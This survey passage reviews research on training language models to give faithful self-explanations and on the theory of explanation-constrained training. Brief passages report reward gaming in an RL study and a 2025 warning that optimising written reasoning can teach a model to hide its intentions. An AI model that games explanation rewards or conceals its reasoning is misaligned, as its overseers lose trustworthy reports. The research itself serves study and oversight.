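Language models can also explain their answers in words. No one can write the correct explanations in advance, because whether "I relied on the word *hate*" is faithful depends on the model that wrote it. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, therefore built their training targets from the model's own behaviour. They used a leave-one-out attribution, scoring each word by how far the probability of the model's original answer fell when they blanked that word out. They took the word with the highest score and turned it into an explanation in one of three styles. For "I hate waking up early", which the model classifies as negative, the targets might be:

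| Style | Target explanation |
|---|---|
| Attribution | "hate" |
| Redaction | The sentence with "hate" blanked out |
| Counterfactual | "I love waking up early" |

They fine-tuned the 7- and 13-billion-parameter versions of the language model Tulu-2 on about 50,000 of these explanations at a time. The tasks were judging sentiment, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and sorting news by topic. An explanation counted as faithful if making the edit it implied changed the model's answer.

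The targets were better than the models' original explanations, but far from perfect. On sentiment, 34.2% of the attribution-style targets for the smaller model passed the test, compared with 12.4% of its original explanations. Many answers do not depend on any single word. Training on the targets still raised the share of faithful explanations in 15 of the 18 combinations of model, task and style. For the larger model on sentiment, the share rose from 14.0% to 25.5% for attribution, from 11.0% to 20.4% for redaction and from 30.3% to 59.5% for counterfactuals. Training on the correct labels instead mostly did little to improve faithfulness or reduced it.

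Some of the benefit carried over to explanation styles that the model had not trained on. After learning to name the important word in sentiment texts (the attribution style), the larger model also got better at blanking out words and at rewriting sentences to reverse its answer. Other kinds of transfer were reliable only for the attribution style. Training that style on sentiment raised faithfulness by 7.2 percentage points on sentence pairs and 4.4 on news, and it also helped when the model could list several words. The model named words that suited the task, commonly "hate" and "love" for sentiment and "Iraq" and "Google" for news, so it had not just memorised a list.

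However, the test is not independent of the training, because both blank out words and check how the answer changes. Leave-one-out can also miss important words when they duplicate each other. In "a bad, awful film", removing either adjective alone may barely change the answer, so the training target could be a less important word.

Training also changed the models' answers. Doi and colleagues report no significant drop in accuracy, but their results show that attribution-style training lowered the larger model's accuracy on news from 81.5% to 59.7%. A less certain classifier may change its answer more easily when any word is removed, which would raise the faithfulness score without improving the explanations. Blanking out random words before and after training would show how much of the gain came from this effect.

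### An intervention as the ground truth

In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) replace the attribution method with an experiment. They ask the model a question, insert a word or phrase into it, and ask again. If the answer changes, the insertion must be the cause, because it is the only difference and they remove the randomness from the model's answers. They then train the model with reinforcement learning. Its explanation of the second answer gets a reward of 1 if it mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise.

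One question describes a model posing as a footballer and asks whether it follows that "a model is doing a shoot". Qwen3-8B, one of the two language models in the study, answered yes. When the researchers changed the statement to "a model is smilingly doing a shoot", it answered "maybe". An explanation of the second answer therefore had to mention "smilingly" to earn the reward:

| Second answer | Mentions "smilingly" | Does not mention it |
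|---|---|---|
| Changes to "maybe" | 1 | 0 |
| Stays "yes" | 0 | 1 |

No explainer is involved, so explainer errors do not affect the reward. The researchers balanced the data so that the insertion changed the answer half the time. A model that always mentions the insertion, or follows any other fixed policy, therefore gets an average reward of 0.5.

They measured success by the correlation between whether the insertion changed the answer and whether the explanation mentioned it. The insertions were either single words or someone's opinion, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table shows the correlation before and after training on the same kind of insertion:

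| Model | Insertion | Familiar datasets | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Word | 0.05 → 0.54 | −0.07 → 0.07 |
| Qwen3-8B | Word | 0.21 → 0.40 | 0.07 → 0.09 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Opinion | 0.04 → 0.66 | 0.01 → 0.25 |
| Qwen3-8B | Opinion | 0.06 → 0.61 | 0.05 → 0.69 |

If a model mentions the insertion half the time, a correlation of 0.66 means that its explanations earn the reward in 83% of cases. The improvement carried over to unfamiliar datasets only for opinions, which use a small set of stock phrases. There was little transfer between the two kinds of insertion. Llama's correlation on inserted words rose to 0.18 after training on opinions, but training on words barely helped with opinions. (The paper's text describes this transfer the other way round from its results table.)

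Cheah and colleagues also trained models to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their decision. The models improved at this on familiar data but still did not mention the influence when they explained their answers. Models seem to need separate training to detect an influence and to report it.

An intervention shows whether the insertion mattered, but software must still check whether the explanation mentions it, and the paper's examples show that this check can wrongly withhold reward or wrongly grant it. Before training, Qwen's explanation of the "smilingly" answer referred to "the idea of smiling" but received no reward. On another question, the word "tutorially" changed Llama's answer. After training, Llama's explanation contained the word only in passing and argued against the answer Llama had just given, yet it received the full reward.

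The reward also covers only one influence, so an explanation that mentions the inserted word can score 1 even if the rest is made up. And it treats influence as all or nothing. With two answer options, a word counts as influential if it lowers the probability of the original answer from 0.51 to 0.49, but not if it lowers it from 0.95 to 0.55.

Another weakness is that Cheah and colleagues recorded only once, before training, which insertions mattered. By the end of training, the reward may be based on decisions the model no longer makes. They did not measure how much the decisions changed, and the paper gives conflicting accounts of whether the final test used the old decisions or the new ones. They looked for signs of gaming and found no increase in copying from the question, but explanations became shorter, especially those that left out the insertion.

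### Can the explanation predict other answers?

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, judge the whole explanation by whether it helps someone predict what the model will do next. Suppose a model says that a patient has heart disease and explains why. A second model, the predictor, sees that answer and guesses what the first model will say about a similar patient. It guesses once without the explanation and once with it. The score, normalised simulatability gain, is

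(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If explanations raise the predictor's accuracy from 70% to 79%, they remove 9 of the 30 points of error, and the score is 0.3. The similar cases come from real datasets and differ from the original in at most two features, which avoids the odd wording that random insertions can produce.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, mostly from medicine and business. Every model's explanations helped the predictors, with scores from 0.11 to 0.37, but 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve into four women. It explained that it would not take active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the men and women.

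A high score does not prove that an explanation draws on knowledge of the model's own workings. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanations with ones from other models that had given the same answer, the average score for the GPT-5 family fell only from 0.359 to 0.317. The other four families showed smaller but consistent drops. Most of the predictive value therefore came from information that another model could supply without access to the reasoning of the model being explained.

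They suggest using the score as a training incentive but have not tried it. An explanation could earn a high score by listing the model's answers to similar cases without giving reasons for them. Training might also make the explanation faithful by changing the model's behaviour to follow its stated rule more closely. Researchers at OpenAI warned in 2025 that optimising a model's written reasoning directly can make that reasoning less informative, because the model may learn to conceal its intentions.

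### Can the attribution teach another model?

Nourbakhsh, Lamsiyah and colleagues (2026) apply a related test to attributions in *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation*. They take a trained translation model, the teacher, and compute maps of how much each word of the source sentence mattered to each word of the translation. They then train a new model, the student, using these maps to adjust its attention. If a map captures how the teacher connects the two sentences, it should help the student translate.

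The table gives results for German to English when the maps multiply the student's attention scores. BLEU measures how closely a translation's word sequences match a reference, on a scale from 0 to 100. In the first column the reference is a human translation, and in the second it is the teacher's own output, which is closer to a test of faithfulness:

| Map given to the student | Human translation | Teacher's output |
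|---|---|---|
| None | 25.8 | 54.6 |
| Attention | 45.8 | 75.4 |
| Value zeroing | 45.8 | 74.2 |
| Integrated gradients | 35.4 | 67.3 |
| Input gradient | 33.8 | 66.6 |
| Gradient SHAP | 29.1 | 59.7 |
| Random numbers | 23.0 | Not reported |

Value zeroing removes the information that one word contributes through attention and measures how much the model's internal representations change. Random maps made the student worse, so the content of the maps matters, whereas the content of the human annotations did not matter in the visual-question experiments by Shrestha's team.

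Nourbakhsh and colleagues computed each map using the translation the student was supposed to produce, and they gave the student the map during testing as well as training. A map can therefore reveal part of the answer, so the large gains do not mean that the students became much better translators. Nourbakhsh and colleagues use the scores only to compare attribution methods.

Even the comparison may favour methods because a transformer can easily learn and use their maps, rather than because the maps are faithful. Nourbakhsh and colleagues trained another transformer to reproduce each method's maps from the source sentence and its translation. The better this transformer recovered the three most important source words for each translated word, the more that method helped the student, with correlations of 0.88 to 0.97. The benefit also depended on where the maps were used, since maps that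 helped in the part of the student that reads the source sentence often did harm in the part that links it to the translation.

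## What guarantees does a training loop on explanations need?

An experiment can show that an explanation loss worked on one dataset, but a guarantee has to cover inputs that nobody has annotated. *Learning with Explanation Constraints* (Pukdee, Sam and colleagues, 2023) develops a theory of when that is possible. It treats explanations as constraints that rule out some of the models training could otherwise choose.

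### Explanations as constraints

In their theory, an explainer g takes a model h and an input x and returns a list of numbers, g(h, x). A set C(x) of acceptable explanations represents what people know about x. With a mask, C(x) contains every attribution that is zero on the masked features. A surrogate loss φ(h, x) measures how badly the model violates the constraint. It is nonnegative, and it is zero whenever g(h, x) is in C(x). For a mask, φ could be the sum of the squared scores on the masked features.

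Training then looks for the model with the fewest errors on n labelled examples, among those whose average surrogate loss on k annotated examples is at most τ. If a model satisfies the constraint on all k annotated examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ its average surrogate loss on new inputs is at most

2R_k(G) + √( ln(4/δ) / 2k )

G is the set of functions φ(h, ·), one for each candidate model. R_k is the Rademacher complexity, which measures how well a set of functions can match k random plus and minus signs. If G can match random signs, a model can satisfy the constraint on the annotated examples and violate it elsewhere.

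A second bound concerns the model's error rate:

err(h) ≤ err(h*) + 2R_n(H) + 2√( ln(4/δ) / 2n )

H is the set of models that satisfy the constraint to within slightly more than τ, and h* is the most accurate model that satisfies it to within slightly less. The constraint makes H smaller, which lowers the second term (complexity), but it may also exclude accurate models, which raises the first. The benefit shrinks as n grows, because the complexity term approaches zero even without the constraint.

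Both error rates refer to new data from the same source as the training data. If calibration patches predict the label in that data, a constraint against using them excludes the most accurate models. The theory therefore explains how explanations can reduce the number of labels needed, but not why they help when a shortcut stops predicting the label.

### The linear case

In a linear model h(x) = w·x, the input gradient is w at every input. Pukdee and colleagues require w to lie within an angle τ of a known correct direction. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1, the complexity is then at most

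(B/√n) · ( p · sin τ + (1 − p)/2 )

B is the maximum length of w, and p is roughly the chance that a random direction lies within τ of perpendicular to the correct one. Without the constraint, the bound is B/√n. With 1,000 features and τ = 0.1 radians (about 6 degrees), p is close to 1 and the constraint reduces the bound to a tenth. Achieving the same reduction in this term without the constraint would take 100 times as many labelled examples.

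A mask has a similar effect. For inputs with an average squared length of at most C², the standard bound is BC/√n. If a mask zeroes the weights on 75 of 100 equally variable features, C² falls to a quarter of its value and the bound halves.

One annotated example is enough here because the gradient is the same everywhere. The general bound is much looser. With 1,000 annotated examples and 95% confidence, it guarantees only that the average angle is at most about 14 degrees. This figure comes from rescaling the angle to lie between 0 and 1, as the bound requires.

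A linear model has the same gradient for every image, so if the masks vary and every pixel is background in at least one image, the model can satisfy all the masks only by setting every weight to zero. A deep network can have a different gradient for each image, but then its gradients on the annotated images are a weaker guide to its gradients on new ones.

Pukdee and colleagues also prove a bound for ReLU networks with one hidden layer, using a surrogate loss that is infinite wherever the gradient is wrong by more than τ. This assumes that the constraint holds at almost every input, not just at the annotated ones. In a synthetic test with 20 annotated examples, networks trained with the paper's method, which also uses unlabelled data, matched the correct gradients on new inputs more closely than those trained with an ordinary gradient penalty.

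With image masks, nobody knows the mask for a new image, so the theory must also assume that some fairly simple rule connects images to the constraints on them. A decoy that always sits in a corner fits this assumption better than a background whose outline changes from image to image.

The theory assumes almost nothing about the explainer g, which can be any function of the model and the input. If g is an edge detector, it ignores the model, so either every model satisfies the constraint or none does. The first bound guarantees only that explanations will remain acceptable on new inputs. In the linear case, this also guarantees acceptable behaviour, because the gradient determines how the model uses each feature. Other models need a separate guarantee that the explanation is faithful.

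### Training a model to have faithful explanations

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, define faithfulness relative to a stated family of interventions, such as replacing words with a blank token, and a tolerance. An attribution is faithful if it meets two conditions:

- Agreement: the scores predict how much each intervention changes the output, to within the tolerance.
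- Validity: training included inputs altered in this way, or explicitly prepared the model for them.

Input gradients can fail on agreement if the intervention removes a whole feature, and occlusion fails on validity if the training data contained no grey boxes.

Both conditions depend on the model as well as the explainer, so developers can design training to meet them. Madsen and colleagues did this with Steerling-8B, a language model. It learns by filling in randomly blanked-out words, so a blank is a familiar input that means "no information here". For agreement, an additive layer represents the score of each possible output word as a sum of contributions from named concepts, plus a remainder, so removing a concept's contribution changes the score by exactly that amount. The model came within about 10% of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized open models trained with 2 to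 16 times as much computation.

Yoshikawa and Iwata (2024), in *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers*, fine-tuned ordinary classifiers for a similar purpose. Their insertion score is the average probability of a class as pixels are added to a blank image, most important first. Their deletion score is the average as pixels are removed from the full image in the same order. Fine-tuning to raise the insertion score and lower the deletion score improved both on every dataset, with little loss of accuracy. But the insertion term is the classification loss on partly blanked images, so some of the improvement may come from classifiers that cope better with blanks rather than from better explanations.

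The choice of interventions determines what the definition of faithfulness guarantees. Leave-one-out scores, for example, perfectly match the effect of removing any single feature, but they can miss features that duplicate each other. For a training loop, the interventions should include the changes that the shortcut will undergo when the model is used.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

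Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that some attribution methods cannot be used to answer certain questions about a model. Their main theorem covers every method that is complete and linear, including SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from a baseline. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on its own function.

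The question is how the output changes when one feature moves within some range around its current value. For any two possible answers, a test that uses only the attribution satisfies

sensitivity ≤ 1 − specificity

where both quantities are worst cases over the models that fit each answer. Guessing achieves the same. The theorem assumes that the candidate models include a wide range of piecewise-linear functions, as ReLU networks do, and that the baseline includes values outside the range.

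Even for a model with one feature, an integrated-gradients score can fail to show how changing the feature would affect the output. Let f(t) = |t − 0.5|, with a baseline of 0. At t = 1, the score is f(1) − f(0) = 0, although lowering t to 0.5 would reduce the output by 0.5. With the same baseline, the function min(2t, 1) has a score of 1 at t = 1, although its output is constant for t ≥ 0.5.

The theorem rules out three uses of SHAP or integrated gradients when nothing else is known about the model:

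- deciding whether the output is sensitive to changes in a feature near its current value
- deciding whether someone should raise or lower a feature to get a better result, such as a loan approval
- deciding whether the model responds to a feature it should ignore, such as a watermark on an X-ray

The theorem does not rule out using the input gradient to predict the effect of a sufficiently small change, using attributions to explain a linear model, or testing a feature directly by changing it many times and querying the model each time. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that about 20,000 queries are enough to detect sensitivity to a group of ten pixels with over 90% probability, if the model's slope is at most 1. Sarpong and Commey say the theorem shows that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once, but it doesn't prove that.

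A worst-case result might hold only in rare cases, so Bilodeau and colleagues also trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Input gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME also performed close to random guessing on images, but the image tests scored single pixels, so they are less relevant to a penalty on a whole region.

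*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features cannot describe some very simple functions with one group of correlated features, whereas scores for groups can.

The main theorem does not rule out a training loop on explanations, because the loop does not have to infer a model's behaviour from its scores. But the proof shows that for any score, including zero, and any behaviour near a given input, some model has both that score and that behaviour. A penalty of zero at one image therefore guarantees nothing about how a flexible model behaves near that image.

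### The penalty must reach the right weights

A loop needs two things: a penalty that can change how the model uses the masked features, and a guarantee that a low penalty means little use of them. The guarantee has the form

if |E_m(f, x)| ≤ ε, then |f(x′) − f(x)| ≤ ω(ε)

E_m is the attribution of the masked features, x′ is any relevant input that differs from x only in those features, and ω(ε) is a limit that shrinks to zero with ε.

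The penalty can affect the shortcut only if the attribution depends on the weights that encode the shortcut. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, call an explanation trivial if it rules out no candidate model. One of their examples is an explainer that always highlights the largest input value.

A less obvious counterexample is the input gradient of a network that first rounds every pixel to black or white. A tiny change to a pixel almost never affects the output, so the gradient is zero at almost every image, whatever the later weights are. The penalty would not change those weights even if the network relied entirely on a patch. A randomization test can catch this extreme case, but an explainer can pass the test by responding to weights unrelated to the shortcut.

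### A zero score must mean no dependence

Training pushes the scores of masked features towards zero, so the loop needs a guarantee that a model with zero scores on those features ignores them. Integrated gradients doesn't provide this guarantee. For example, its score for t in the function |t − 0.5| can be zero, even though the function depends on t if t can take values between 0 and 1.

Training rarely drives a score to exactly zero, so a small score must also mean a small effect. If a score were the cube of a feature's true effect, an effect of 0.1 would give a score of 0.001 and a squared penalty of one millionth. Reducing the effect further would barely lower the penalty.

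*How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) proves a bound of this kind for models with d features and outputs between 0 and 1. If a feature's average absolute SHAP score is at most ε, some function that ignores the feature differs from the model by a mean squared error of less than d²ε. With 10 features and a score of 0.001, the error is below 0.1. With the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the score would have to be below about 0.0000016 for the bound to guarantee anything.

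Removing a shortcut does not require the reverse implication, that a feature with no effect has a score of zero. But without this guarantee, a penalty on the scores can distort a model that already ignores the shortcut, as can happen with Grad-CAM.

### The guarantee must cover the inputs the model will meet

The SHAP bound holds only if the average covers every combination of the values that the features can take, including combinations missing from the data. Consider a model with the output

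f(x₁, x₂) = x₁(1 − 6x₂)

and a dataset with three equally common points: (−1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). When x₂ is 0, changing x₁ from −1 to 1 raises the output from −1 to 1. Yet the SHAP score of x₁ is zero at all three points.

With two features, SHAP scores x₁ by averaging two differences. At (1, 0), the first is the average output with x₁ fixed at 1, minus the overall average. Since x₂ is 0 in two-thirds of the data and 1 in the rest, this is (2/3) × 1 + (1/3) × (−5) − 0 = −1. The second is the actual output minus the average output with x₂ fixed at 0, which is 1 − 0 = 1. The score is therefore 0, because SHAP evaluated the model at (1, 1), a combination that never occurs in the data. At (1, 1), the score is −3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found the same kind of failure with data arranged in a ring.

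Checking every combination removes this loophole. Let v₁(x₁) be the average output with x₁ fixed, v₂(x₂) the average with x₂ fixed, and v the overall average. If the SHAP score for x₁ is zero everywhere, then the output f(x₁, x₂) equals v₂(x₂) − v₁(x₁) + v. Averaging both sides over x₂ gives v₁(x₁) = 2v − v₁(x₁), so v₁(x₁) always equals v. The output is then v₂(x₂), which does not depend on x₁.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues shuffle each column of a data table separately before computing SHAP. Shuffling pixels this way would turn photographs into noise, so swapping whole masked regions between images would be a more natural equivalent.

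The skin-lesion data have a similar gap, because malignant images have no patches and therefore no masks. Suppose the network's output includes a term c·t·s, where t is 1 if there is a patch and s is 1 if the lesion looks malignant, and both are otherwise 0. If s is zero for every benign training image, t·s is zero on every training image, so the task loss doesn't depend on c. The term's gradient with respect to t is c·s, which is zero on every image with a mask, so the explanation loss doesn't limit c either. A patch beside a melanoma would still change the output by c. The bounds in the theory of explanation constraints don't cover this case, because such images don't occur in the training distribution.

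Even close to the training images, a gradient guarantees little without further conditions. Günther and colleagues call an explanation informative if it reduces the Rademacher complexity of the models that remain possible. The gradient at one point isn't informative for differentiable functions in general, because the function can change arbitrarily fast nearby. It becomes informative if the gradient's size and rate of change are both limited, though the rate limit only needs to hold within a stated radius. For a training loop, limiting the masked gradient throughout a region is more direct, since it also limits how far the output can change there.

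### The guarantee must survive training

As with the softmax shift, an explainer can fail once training optimises its output. Suppose a patch affects the output through two paths with weights w₁ and w₂, and the explainer reads only the first path. With a task loss of (w₁ + w₂ − 2)², gradient descent from equal starting weights ends at w₁ = w₂ = 1. The explainer then reports exactly half the true effect, which is good enough to detect the patch and compare its importance between images. Now add the explanation loss:

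(w₁ + w₂ − 2)² + λw₁²

The minimum is at w₁ = 0 and w₂ = 2. The score has fallen to zero, but the patch has the same total effect as before.

The guarantee must therefore hold for all weights that penalised training could reach, not just those ordinary training produces. Steerling's additive layer meets this standard for its concepts' contributions, because the sum is exact whatever the weights are. But a penalty on a "calibration patch" concept could still push information about patches into another concept or the remainder. Madsen and colleagues warn of this leakage and add losses to limit it.

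A loss on the change in output when the masked features change also survives training, because the score is the behaviour itself.

### What only diagnosis needs

People who use an attribution to find out what a model relies on need several properties that a loop with fixed masks can do without:

| Property | Use in diagnosis | With a squared penalty on masked scores |
|---|---|---|
| Correct ranking of features | Finding the most important evidence | The mask already marks what to suppress |
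| Comparable scales between images | Finding where the model relies on a feature most | Any fixed positive scale keeps the minimum at zero |
| Correct signs | Separating evidence for a class from evidence against it | Squaring removes the sign |
| Scores that add up to the output | Working out each feature's share of a prediction | The penalty does not use shares |
| Accurate scores outside the mask | Discovering unknown shortcuts | The penalty ignores these scores |

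Very uneven scales can still slow training. Losses that compare scores inside and outside a mask, such as the Energy loss, also need reasonably accurate scores in both regions. An interactive loop needs the diagnostic properties as well.

For diagnosis, Sarpong and Commey recommend reporting the choices that determine what a score means, including the baseline and how the explainer represents a missing feature. In a training loop, these choices matter when they affect which models score zero. For example, with a baseline of 0, the integrated-gradients score of |t − 0.5| at t = 1 is 0, so the penalty is zero even though the model uses the feature. Changing the baseline to 0.5 raises the score to 0.5, and the penalty is no longer zero.

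### When the mask is wrong

No explainer can make up for a wrong or incomplete mask. In the two-weight loss above, let w₁ now be the weight on a patch, which the mask covers, and w₂ the weight on a ruler at the edge of the photograph, which it doesn't. With a perfect explainer, the penalty removes the patch's influence, but the weight on the ruler doubles from 1 to 2, so the model relies on shortcuts as much as before. As Heo and colleagues note, people usually design masks to counter a shortcut they already know about, which leaves others uncovered.

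If the mask covers useful evidence, a more faithful explainer makes training enforce that mistake more thoroughly. This raises the error of the best permitted model in the error bound, and annotating more examples in the same way does not lower it. A larger τ permits better models again, but may also permit models that use the shortcut. *From Attribution to Action* likewise links better masks to tighter error bounds on unfamiliar data.

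Some mask errors do less harm than others. A box that is too large, for example, only leaves some background unpenalised. Ghitu and colleagues found that the harm from misplaced masks was partly offset when they covered regions with high gradients. Clear instructions can reduce annotators' mistakes, but *Leveraging Explanations in Interactive Machine Learning* (2022) cautions that instructions cannot prevent every mistake.

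Even an accurate outline of an object may be the wrong constraint because, as Dembinsky and colleagues point out, it need not match the evidence a network uses. For example, if a network compares a lesion with the surrounding skin, masking everything outside the lesion would remove legitimate evidence.
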